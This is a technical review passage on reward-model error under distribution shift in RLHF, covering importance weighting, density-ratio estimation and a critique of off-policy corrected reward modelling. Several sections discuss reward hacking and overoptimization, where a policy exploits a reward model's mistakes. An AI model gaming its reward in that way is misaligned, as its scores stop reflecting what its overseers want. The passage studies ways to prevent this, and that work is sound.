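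Li and colleagues allow for misspecification and use two datasets, one of human preferences and one recording how actions change the state of the world. Each dataset has its own shift, and the two shifts add rather than multiply in the final bound. In RLHF, the preference data are the main concern, because a language model's state is just the text so far and adding a token changes it in a known way. How fast the error shrinks depends mostly on the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, which may be much smaller than the number of inputs to the network. This is encouraging for reward models if human preferences depend on relatively few features of a response.

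### What happens when the weights come from the reward model

The bounds so far take a reward model as given. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* analyzes how a small neural network learns one. It assumes that the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input and that the inputs follow a normal distribution. The network first finds this direction and then fits the shape of the reward along it. It learns from noisy numerical ratings, which are simpler than pairwise preferences.

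The paper makes the same point as the others, that a small prediction error on the reference distribution does not guarantee a good policy. It also analyses giving more weight in training to the regions that the policy will visit. The ideal weight for an input would be proportional to $e^{r^*(x)/\beta}$, because the best policy reweights the reference distribution in that proportion, but the true reward $r^*$ is unknown. One substitute for $r^*$ is the observed rating. Another is the score from an earlier, imperfect reward model, which is closer to what developers could use in practice.

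Weights from an imperfect earlier reward model make the bound worse. They may concentrate on a small region that the model overrates, which leaves few useful examples and magnifies any errors there. Suppose the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak and the network uses ten independent directions. Halving $\beta$ then multiplies the part of the bound due to limited data by about 2.6 with weights from the ratings, but by about 11 with weights from the earlier model. These figures exclude a coverage factor that also depends on $\beta$. The bound is an upper limit in a stylized setting, so actual errors may grow more slowly.

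A lower $\beta$ lets the policy optimize reward more aggressively, but it also makes the reward model's errors more harmful. The paper therefore recommends choosing $\beta$ from the range in which the learning error stays tolerable, even if the ideal policy would call for a lower value. The result also gives reason for caution about importance weighting in RLHF, because when a policy is trained against a reward model, that model's errors carry over into the policy's density ratios.

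### From diagnosis to repair

These bounds can help diagnose reward error under shift, but they do not correct it. They are also hard to apply because they measure training error as distance from the true reward. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels do not provide this distance. Researchers could calculate it in an experiment with a gold reward model, but developers working with human preferences cannot. A large coverage coefficient shows only that the reward model might be wrong about the policy's responses, since the model may have extrapolated correctly.

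The theoretical work therefore does little to contradict the claim by Ackermann et al. that nobody had investigated adaptation methods for overoptimization. Song et al. and Li et al. had analysed distribution shift before 2025, using concepts that also appear in the literature on covariate shift. But Song et al.'s method, HyPO, constrains the policy, and Li et al. evaluate policies with a reward model fitted in the ordinary way.

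In theory, weighting each response's error by its density ratio could reduce this problem. In the three-response example, the mistake on $y_3$ adds only 0.0025 to the average squared error, so a reward model with limited capacity might achieve a lower loss by fitting $y_1$ and $y_2$ more closely instead. Weighting would raise the contribution of $y_3$ to 0.225, so correcting the mistake would reduce the loss much more. It would also increase variance, because a few rare examples would carry most of the weight.

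## Importance weighting: the method and its limits

Importance weighting estimates a model's loss on one distribution using labelled examples from another, by multiplying each example's loss by its density ratio. It needs no new labels, but it increases variance, and in large neural networks the weights sometimes make no lasting difference.

### The weighting identity

Write $\ell(u,c)$ for the loss on an input $u$ with label $c$ and, as before, $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the target distribution. Then

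$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell] = \sum_{u,c} q(u,c)\,\ell(u,c) = \sum_{u,c} p(u,c)\,\frac{q(u,c)}{p(u,c)}\,\ell(u,c) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[w\,\ell]$$

We multiply and divide each term by $p(u,c)$, which introduces the ratio $q(u,c)/p(u,c)$. Under covariate shift, the label probabilities in this ratio cancel, leaving $w(u) = q(u)/p(u)$. The average of $w\,\ell$ over the training examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target, so minimizing it fits the model to the target.

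The identity holds only if $p$ is positive wherever $q$ is, which is known as the support condition. If the target distribution contains inputs that the training distribution never produces, there are no training examples of them to reweight. Language models meet this condition, as Ackermann and colleagues note, because they give every response some probability (unless a sampler cuts off unlikely tokens). Even so, some responses are too rare to turn up in any preference dataset.

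### When the model cannot fit the truth

Suppose the input $u$ is 1, 2 or 3 and the correct output is $u^2$, but the model can only be a straight line through the origin, $au$.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Training probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Target probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 1/6 | 1 | 6 |

With squared error and unlimited data, the best slope is $a = \mathbb{E}_p[w u^3]/\mathbb{E}_p[w u^2]$. Without weights this is $5.7/2.7$, or 2.11, and the loss on the target is 4.40. With weights it is $18.7/6.7$, or 2.79, which lowers the target loss to 1.31 but raises the loss on the training distribution from 1.47 to 2.71. No line fits all three points, so weighting can only move the errors to inputs that are rare in the target.

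With a second term, $au + bu^2$, the model fits all three points exactly, whatever positive weights are used. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that this contrast is general. The density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified and there is enough data, while equal weights are best when the model is correctly specified. For moderate samples the best weights lie in between, and Shimodaira chose them by minimizing a variant of an information criterion, a formula that estimates the expected loss.

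Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) explains why a correct model needs no weights. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the true label probabilities have the lowest expected loss at each input, because any other probabilities add a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Parameters that are best at every input are also best on average, however often each input occurs. Weighting by the density ratio therefore corrects no bias and only adds noise.

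### The price in variance

The cost of weighting depends on the weights' second moment, $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$. If the losses vary about equally everywhere, a weighted average over $n$ examples is as noisy as an unweighted average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}$$

examples, which statisticians call the effective sample size. In practice they estimate it from the data as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. In the example the second moment is $0.6/36 + 0.3 + 3.6 \approx 3.92$, so 1,000 examples count as about 255.

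This second moment is also the square of the coverage coefficient in the bound by Tang and colleagues, so it measures both how much damage a shift could do and how much data it takes to correct for it. In the earlier example with three responses, the second moment was 81, so 1,000 labelled responses would count as about 12. The problem is worse for preference data, because the weight of a pair is the product of two ratios. The second moment for pairs is 81 squared, or about 6,600, so 1,000 pairs would count as less than one. The pairs with the largest weight would usually be missing from the data.

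Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for the weighted reward model. The bound is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of preference pairs, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes a hundred times as much data.

With a correct model, all of this cost is avoidable. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood is then as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Shimodaira had compared it only with other weighted methods, and only in the limit of unlimited data. Under regularity conditions, and once the sample is large enough, the excess loss on the target is of order

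$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices on the source (training) and target distributions, which measure how much an example reveals about each parameter. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_S$ reflects how imprecise the estimated parameters are, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ how much that imprecision matters on the target.

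The density ratio does not appear in this expression, so a shift can increase the unweighted error far less than the weighted error. In a linear regression with ten normally distributed features, shifting the target's mean by three standard deviations raises the trace from 10 to 19, which roughly doubles the unweighted error. The second moment of the weights is $e^9$, about 8,100, so with weighting, 1,000 examples would again count as less than one.

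Ge and colleagues confirm that if the model is misspecified, the unweighted estimate can converge to the wrong answer when the weighted one does not. Their guarantee for weighting requires the density ratio to be bounded above, and their proof that weighting is the best possible method covers only a specially constructed case.

Reward models are hard to classify as well specified or misspecified. Ge and colleagues suggest that modern networks are so expressive that they are approximately well specified, while Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences lie outside what the reward model can represent. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) had already argued against relying on a big enough model to make weighting unnecessary. A very flexible model has very high variance, so practitioners settle for one of intermediate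 complexity, which they usually choose by its error on held-out training data, and that estimate is itself biased under covariate shift. A theorem that assumes finitely many parameters and plentiful data may also have little bearing on a network with billions of parameters and 100,000 comparisons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge a 2023 proof by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright that, for one common family of far more flexible models, unweighted fitting can be worse than the best method.

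### Weaker weights

Most remedies for high variance accept some bias in return. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. A third option is the relative density ratio, which Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, introduced because ordinary ratios fluctuate so much. It compares the target with a mixture of the two distributions:

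$$w_\alpha(u) = \frac{q(u)}{\alpha\,p(u) + (1-\alpha)\,q(u)}$$

This can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ no example counts more than twice. Applied to the straight-line example, the methods give these results:

| Weights | Slope | Target loss with unlimited data | What 1,000 examples count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 4.40 | 1,000 |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 2.47 | 2.00 | 643 |
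| Flattened, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2.54 | 1.74 | 624 |
| Clipped at 3 | 2.65 | 1.44 | 403 |
| Full | 2.79 | 1.31 | 255 |

Flattening the weights halfway gives most of the improvement while keeping well over half of the effective sample. This trade-off is specific to this example, but partial weights are often a sensible compromise when data are limited.

Self-normalizing is a milder remedy that divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by the number of examples. If a sample of ten contained two 3s instead of one, the weights could add up to 15, and dividing by 10 would overstate the loss. Self-normalizing introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. It makes an estimate of the loss more stable, but it does not change which parameters minimize the training loss, because it divides the whole loss by one number. The heaviest examples therefore still dominate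 the fit.

Ordinary cross-validation fails as a way to choose $\lambda$ because it measures error on held-out data that also comes from the training distribution. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) weight the held-out errors by the density ratio too, and prove that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the target loss for any model and any loss function. They tested it by fitting a straight line to a curve, with 150 training points centred on 1 and a target centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary cross-validation chose values of $\lambda$ with an average target error of 0.356. The weighted version reduced this to 0.077, close to the 0.069 they obtained by using the test answers to choose $\lambda$.

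The best $\lambda$ varied from sample to sample. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single exponent ignores this uncertainty, and averages over models instead. Neither approach fully avoids the variance problem, because weighted held-out data give a noisy estimate of the target loss when their effective sample size is small.

### Where the density ratio comes from

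In most applications, $p$ and $q$ are unknown and only samples from each are available. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing can give poor results, because density estimation is hard when inputs have many dimensions, and dividing by a small, badly estimated number magnifies the error. Statisticians therefore developed ways to estimate the ratio directly.

Kernel mean matching weights the training points to make the training sample resemble the target sample. A kernel, which measures similarity between inputs, defines a large set of features, and the method computes the weights that bring the weighted training averages of these features closest to the target averages. It produces weights only for the training points, which makes it hard to tune the kernel by cross-validation.

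Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, avoid that difficulty with the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). They model the ratio as a sum of bell-shaped bumps, $\hat w(u)$, centred on points from the target sample. They then solve

$$\max_{\hat w \ge 0}\; \sum_{j \in \text{target}} \log \hat w(u_j) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{training}} \hat w(u_i) = 1$$

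The objective pushes the ratio up where target points lie, and the constraint that $\hat w$ times the training density must be a probability distribution stops it from rising everywhere. Every local optimum of this problem is also a global one. The width of the bumps can be chosen using held-out target points, which need no labels.

Least-squares importance fitting minimizes the squared distance between $\hat w$ and the true ratio $w$. It doesn't require knowing $w$, because the weighting identity turns the unknown term $\mathbb{E}_p[w\hat w]$ into $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat w]$. This leaves $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w^2] - \mathbb{E}_q[\hat w]$ to minimize, and both averages can be estimated from samples.

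The gains in early tests were modest. The KLIEP paper reports average errors on nine benchmark datasets with an artificial shift, scaled so that the error without weights is 1.00. KLIEP averaged 0.94. Kernel mean matching averaged 0.98 at the best of its three reported settings and 1.20 at the worst. Estimating the two densities separately gave 1.07, worse than not weighting.

Language models are a special case because both densities can be computed. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the preceding ones, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. If the SFT policy and the current policy are both still available, the importance weight of an old response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the SFT policy. Off-policy corrected reward modelling (Ackermann et al.) relies on this. The weight can't be computed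 this way for a public dataset whose responses came from models that are unknown or no longer available.

An exact ratio also has the disadvantage of reflecting every difference between the two policies, including differences in wording that have nothing to do with quality, whereas KLIEP smooths its estimates. If the new policy writes "for instance" where the old one wrote "for example", the ratio changes sharply, though readers would like both equally. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies weights in a learned, compressed representation of the input and describes a trade-off in which ignoring a shift that affects the labels causes bias, while weighting for one that doesn't only increases the error.

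### Why long responses make it worse

The density ratio of a response is a product of token ratios:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Small differences compound. Suppose that at every position the SFT policy chose between two tokens with equal probability, and that training has moved the odds to 55:45. The second moment of each token's ratio is $0.55^2/0.5 + 0.45^2/0.5 = 1.01$, which looks harmless. For a response of $T$ tokens, however, it is $1.01^T$, and for a pair of responses $1.01^{2T}$.

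| Length of each response | Second moment for a pair | What 1,000 pairs count as |
|---|---|---|
| 53 tokens | 2.9 | 348 |
| 200 tokens | 54 | 19 |
| 500 tokens | 21,000 | 0.05 |

With 500 tokens, a typical pair has a weight of about 0.007, although the average weight is 1. A few very rare pairs with very large weights raise the average, and most datasets would not contain them. Real policies change much more at some tokens than at others, but the exponential growth remains. Weighting is therefore much more promising for short summaries than for long chat answers or chains of reasoning.

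In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a question, read a critique and write a second answer. They then trained the model to give the improved answer without the critique. Because the second answers come from a different distribution, an unbiased update requires density ratios. Compared with full or clipped ratios, using no ratios consistently gave the most stable training and the best final results. They concluded that the variance from the ratios did more harm than the bias from dropping them. Their ratios corrected the policy's updates rather than a reward model's loss, and the bias may have been unusually benign because the second answers were often better than the first.

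### Do the weights matter in deep networks?

A different objection is that large networks can fit their training data perfectly. The model with the extra $bu^2$ term had the same solution for any weights, and something similar can happen to a neural network that has memorized its labels, even if it is wrong on other data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They weighted the two classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, no less than the 78% agreement between networks that differed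 only in their random starting point.

Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. It persisted when they gave 5% of the images in each class the wrong label, because the network memorized the errors. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. They found the L2 result awkward because how much the weights correct then depends on the regularization strength, which has nothing to do with the density ratio. Discarding examples from one class shifted the predictions where weighting failed.

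The loss function explains much of this. Let $z$ be the margin by which a network gets an example right. For large $z$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives $e^{-(z - \log w)}$. A weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 5.5. If the network can separate the data, training raises the margins without limit, and this offset eventually becomes negligible. The Bradley–Terry loss for reward models is the same logistic loss, with $z$ as the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's reward.

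In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that when a linear classifier is trained on separable data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin whatever the weights. The weights affect only the speed of convergence, which is extremely slow. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. On data that no linear boundary can separate, the weights have a permanent effect.

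Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights lose their influence because of the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the network. They used a loss that falls off like $1/z$ instead, so that a weight keeps its influence at any margin. On two image datasets, this loss with weights was up to 9% more accurate than the usual loss with weights, even though the networks fitted their training data perfectly. They also show theoretically that the weights should be exaggerated. If one class is 10 times as common as the other, the best weight in their setting is about $10^3$ rather than 10. This is the reverse of flattening, and would be disastrous for density ratios that already span many orders of magnitude.

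Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) are more pessimistic in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, where ERM (empirical risk minimization) means ordinary unweighted training. For squared error, they prove that a linear model with more parameters than examples converges to the same solution with or without weights, and that very wide neural networks come arbitrarily close to doing so. In a linear model, each gradient step moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs, and only one point reachable this way fits every label. The result also covers methods that change the weights during training, including most of those that train against a worst-case distribution. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The result does not rule out new loss functions, so it is compatible with the remedy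 Wang and colleagues propose.

Later work has mostly refined these findings. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a small replication on CIFAR-10, with the same early effect, fading and partial recovery under L2 regularization. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies networks in which developers retrain only the last layer. Weights should still work there because there are fewer parameters than examples. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) addresses the main practical condition for using weights, which is early stopping.

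Reward model training probably stops early enough for the weights to have an effect. Developers commonly train reward models for only one or a few passes to avoid overfitting, whereas Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes before the most heavily weighted BERT models stabilized. Annotators also disagree often enough that a reward model can't get every pair right without memorizing. But the stopping time then partly determines how strongly the weights act, so a developer who sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 cannot be sure how much correction the trained reward model will contain. Keeping each pair with a probability proportional to its weight and discarding the rest, as Byrd and Lipton's results might suggest, would avoid that uncertainty. However, even in the straight-line example, where the largest weight is only 6, this would discard five out of six examples.

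## Off-policy corrected reward modelling

In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues applied importance weighting to reward models. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), retrains the reward model several times during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to preference pairs whose responses the current policy is most likely to generate. It needs no new responses or labels.

In the main experiment, OCRM raised a small summarization model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%. However, the method changes the KL penalty as well as reweighting the preference pairs, and in the one experiment that tested the two changes separately, the new penalty alone produced most of the gain. The importance weights barely differed between preference pairs.

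### Why more SFT data would not help

Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it approaches the right value as the data grow without limit. Ackermann and colleagues argue that ordinary reward modelling is inconsistent for every policy update after the first. As described earlier, unlimited SFT data lead to $\theta^\circ$, the best parameters for the SFT policy's pairs, rather than to $\theta^*$, the best ones for the current policy's. With $L_\pi$ for the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over pairs from the current policy $\pi$,

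$$L_\pi(\theta^\circ) \ge L_\pi(\theta^*)$$

The error in the reward carries over to the policy gradient, the direction in which reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. Running reinforcement learning for longer therefore doesn't remove the error.

The argument depends on misspecification, the assumption that no reward model in the class matches human preferences exactly. If one did, it would be the best choice for every policy and the two sides would be equal. Ackermann and colleagues write that equality typically holds only at the first training step, which is true only because they make this assumption.

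They then extend the argument from reward models to policies. Under $\theta^*$, a policy optimal for $\theta^\circ$ cannot earn more reward than one optimal for $\theta^*$. This is true by definition, but so is the reverse under $\theta^\circ$, and neither statement involves the human reward. Moreover, $\theta^*$ is the best fit only for the current policy's responses, and a policy trained against it will soon produce different ones. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their correction removes one cause of inconsistency but does not guarantee an optimal policy.

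In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reward model agreed with the gold reward model on the policy's summaries. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model's accuracy fell toward 50% (chance) as the policy moved away from the SFT policy.

Misspecification may not be the main reason, though. Ono and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs from the SFT policy between 116,000 and 2.3 million. Their method, which gives less weight to policy updates that a small change in the reward model would reverse, had the largest advantage over ordinary training with 116,000 pairs, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. If misspecification had caused all the error, more SFT data would not have narrowed the gap. Part of the error therefore seems to have come from having too few pairs,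 and importance weighting tends to make that kind of error worse.

### The weight of a preference pair

Ackermann and colleagues weight each old pair by the density ratio for pairs given earlier. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, this is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The preference probability cancels because an annotator chooses between two given texts in the same way whichever model wrote them. The weight therefore does not depend on the preference probabilities, which are unknown, or on which response won. If the policy has become three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair has a weight of 1.5 either way.

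In the experiments, the two distributions differed slightly even before the first update, because Ackermann and colleagues sampled the SFT pairs at a temperature of 1.0 but the policy's training responses at 0.7, which favors likely tokens more strongly.

### The error bound

Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on $N$ preference pairs. If the unweighted loss on any pair is at most $C$ and every weight is at most $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

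$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of reward differences that the class of reward models can represent. Its Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can fit random labels on $N$ pairs. For models with bounded parameters, this complexity goes to zero as $N$ grows, and so does the second term, which makes the weighted estimate consistent. The factor $W$ appears because a weight can multiply a single pair's influence on the average by up to $W$.

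The bound is useful only when the weights are small. For the 278,496 pairs in the language experiments, with rewards between $-1$ and $1$ and 95% confidence, the second term is about $0.011\,W$. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is uninformative once $W$ exceeds about 60. Raw weights for language models are far larger. Flattened weights stay small, but they change the loss being minimized, so the theorem no longer implies that the estimate approaches $\theta^*$.

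Ackermann and colleagues also compare the weighted estimate with the ordinary one, $\hat\theta$. They show that, on the current policy's pairs, the loss of $\hat\theta$ exceeds that of $\tilde\theta$ by at most

$$\underbrace{L_\pi(\hat\theta) - L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\hat\theta)}_{(a)} \;+\; \underbrace{L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta^*) - L_\pi(\theta^*)}_{(b)}$$

They state that (a) and (b) are both positive whenever the two policies differ, "from the definition of the minimizers". The definitions imply less than that. The same sum can be rearranged as

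$$\big[L_\pi(\hat\theta) - L_\pi(\theta^*)\big] + \big[L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta^*) - L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\hat\theta)\big]$$

The first bracket cannot be negative, because $\theta^*$ minimizes $L_\pi$. With unlimited data the second cannot be negative either, because $\hat\theta$ then minimizes $L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. So the sum of (a) and (b) is at least zero, but one of them can be negative. For example:

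| Parameters | Loss on SFT pairs | Loss on current policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat\theta$ | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Each set of parameters is better on its own distribution, as the definitions require, but (a) is $-0.10$ and (b) is $0.20$ because the current policy's pairs are easier to judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found something similar in practice. Under one form of training, a fixed reward model had a lower loss on the trained policy's pairs than on the initial policy's, which makes (a) negative.

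The error matters little, because even a correct upper bound could not show that ordinary reward modelling is worse. Such a bound would also hold if there were no difference. The conclusion follows more simply from the first inequality. With unlimited data, the ordinary reward model's excess loss is $L_\pi(\theta^\circ) - L_\pi(\theta^*)$, which is positive unless $\theta^\circ$ is also best for the current policy.

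### The training procedure

Since the policy changes with every update, an exact correction would require a new reward model every time. That would take far too much computation, so OCRM works in rounds. In each round, developers:

1. calculate the weight of every preference pair from the current policy and the SFT policy;
2. train a new reward model on the same pairs with these weights;
3. make the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty;
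4. reset the optimizer and PPO's value function, which predicts how much reward the policy will earn;
5. train the policy with PPO for another $k$ samples.

In the first round the current policy is the SFT policy, so every weight is 1 and training is ordinary RLHF. A three-round run therefore retrains the reward model twice. The third step centres the KL penalty on the current policy. This makes sense if the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, since the new reward model is most accurate near the current policy. The fourth step discards predictions that PPO learned from the old reward model's scores.

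The correction goes out of date during each round, because the weights match the policy at the start of the round and the policy then changes. In experiments with Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining every 100,000 samples led to a better final policy than retraining every 50,000, 25,000 or 10,000, and to a higher gold score at the same KL divergence, even though more frequent retraining should keep the correction more up to date. They suspect the cause is the value function, whose predictions were poor for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a reset. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments still provide no direct evidence that a more up-to-date correction is better.

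### A test in two dimensions

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a problem simple enough to plot. The policy receives no prompt and chooses a point in a square, and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The initial policy is a broad normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, far too small to represent the true reward across the whole square.

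With ordinary PPO, the true reward rose at first and then fell, as the reward model became less accurate around the points the policy now chose. With OCRM, which retrained the reward model every 200,000 samples in this experiment, accuracy recovered and the policy came close to the optimum within three rounds.

This is good evidence that the theory works when its assumptions hold. The reward model is clearly misspecified, and the initial policy covers the square well enough to make unflattened weights usable. For example, if the policy came to concentrate within about 0.2 of a point 0.7 from the centre, the second moment of the weights would be about 13 for one choice and 170 for a pair, so 1,000 pairs would count as about six. That is a large loss of data, but a large simulated dataset can make up for it. For long texts, the same calculation gave values in the thousands even when the policy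 had changed only slightly at each token.

### Results with language models

In the language experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the preference pairs and scored the final policies. It always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. The first task was to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset, and the second was to answer short chatbot requests from AlpacaFarm in at most 106 tokens. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model scored above the dataset's reference response.

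| Task | Model | SFT | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
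| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

For Pythia 6.9B, Ackermann and colleagues replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value function. In every comparison they ran, OCRM with three rounds also beat weighted preference optimization, which adds weights to DPO, and reward learning on policy, which retrains the reward model on the policy's own unlabelled responses.

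The first row is the most reliable because it averages three runs, each with its own SFT model and preference data. The 10.7-point difference between PPO and three rounds of OCRM is much larger than their standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. Two rounds of OCRM also beat PPO, using 200,000 training samples compared with PPO's 300,000.

Every other row comes from a single run. The largest gain, 28 points with Pythia 2.8B, owes much to an unusually weak baseline, since PPO did worse with this model than with one less than half its size. Ackermann and colleagues used the default KL penalty of 0.05 for both of these models because they lacked the resources to tune it. When Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned the penalty for GRPO on the same task and gold model, Pythia 2.8B reached 68.5%. OCRM's 75.4% is about seven points higher than that.

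The chatbot gains are between three and four points, which could easily be due to chance if single runs vary as much on this task as PPO's did on summaries.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a more realistic source of feedback, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to choose between summaries in training and to judge the results. Pythia 1B won 30.1% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning, 57.0% after PPO, 62.9% after two rounds of OCRM and 70.4% after three. GPT-4.1 Nano slightly favored whichever summary came first, so the final evaluation presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent choices as ties. The experiment shows that the gain does not depend on one particular gold model.

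More rounds increased the win rate, but the fifth added little. In another single run with Pythia 1B, the win rate was 59.7% with PPO, 68.6% with two rounds, 71.7% with three, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. OCRM also outperformed PPO when the preference dataset was smaller, although the offline methods outperformed both when data were scarce.

On eight A100 processors, three rounds of OCRM took 653 minutes, 19% longer than the 549 minutes for PPO. Each retraining took about 52 minutes, including 10 to calculate the weights. The policy's answers also became slightly less varied. Twenty answers to the same chatbot prompt had an average of 11.9 distinct meanings after PPO and 11.3 after three rounds of OCRM.

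A win rate of 90% does not mean that people would prefer the model's summaries 90% of the time. For one test post, which asks for advice about a dog that has eaten chocolate, the gold model gave the human reference summary a score of $-12.7$ and OCRM's summary $-7.06$. The reference includes the writer's fear that the dog will "keel over and die", whereas OCRM's summary ends by asking for advice. A reader might well prefer the reference. Ackermann and colleagues say that, in this setup, they care more about the gold score than about what people would prefer.

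### How strong were the weights?

For the language models, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. They also used relative weights with $\alpha = 0.9$, which cap each weight at 10 before flattening and at about 1.002 after.

The logarithm of a pair's raw weight is the sum of the two responses' log probability ratios. Suppose this sum is 50 higher for one pair than for another, which is plausible because the trained policies reached a KL divergence of around 60 from the SFT policy. The raw weights would then differ by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. After flattening, they would differ by a factor of $e^{0.05}$, or about 5%.

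Flattening the weights this strongly solves the variance problem. If the logarithms of the raw weights were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25, the 278,496 pairs would still be worth about 278,300 equally weighted pairs. But the flattening also removes nearly all of the correction. In the logistic loss, once a pair is ranked correctly by a wide margin, a weight of 1.05 has about the same effect as reducing that margin by 0.05.

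Ackermann and colleagues write that, because the chatbot answers have 106 tokens, an exponent of 0.001 approximately gives the geometric mean of the token ratios, and they suggest this as a guideline. A geometric mean would be a sensible choice, because it measures how much the policy has changed per token and does not explode with length. But the geometric mean of 106 ratios requires an exponent of $1/106$, or 0.0094, and a pair, with 212 ratios, requires $1/212$, or 0.0047. The exponent they used is about nine times smaller than the first and five times smaller than the second. It would give a geometric mean for pairs of 500-token answers.

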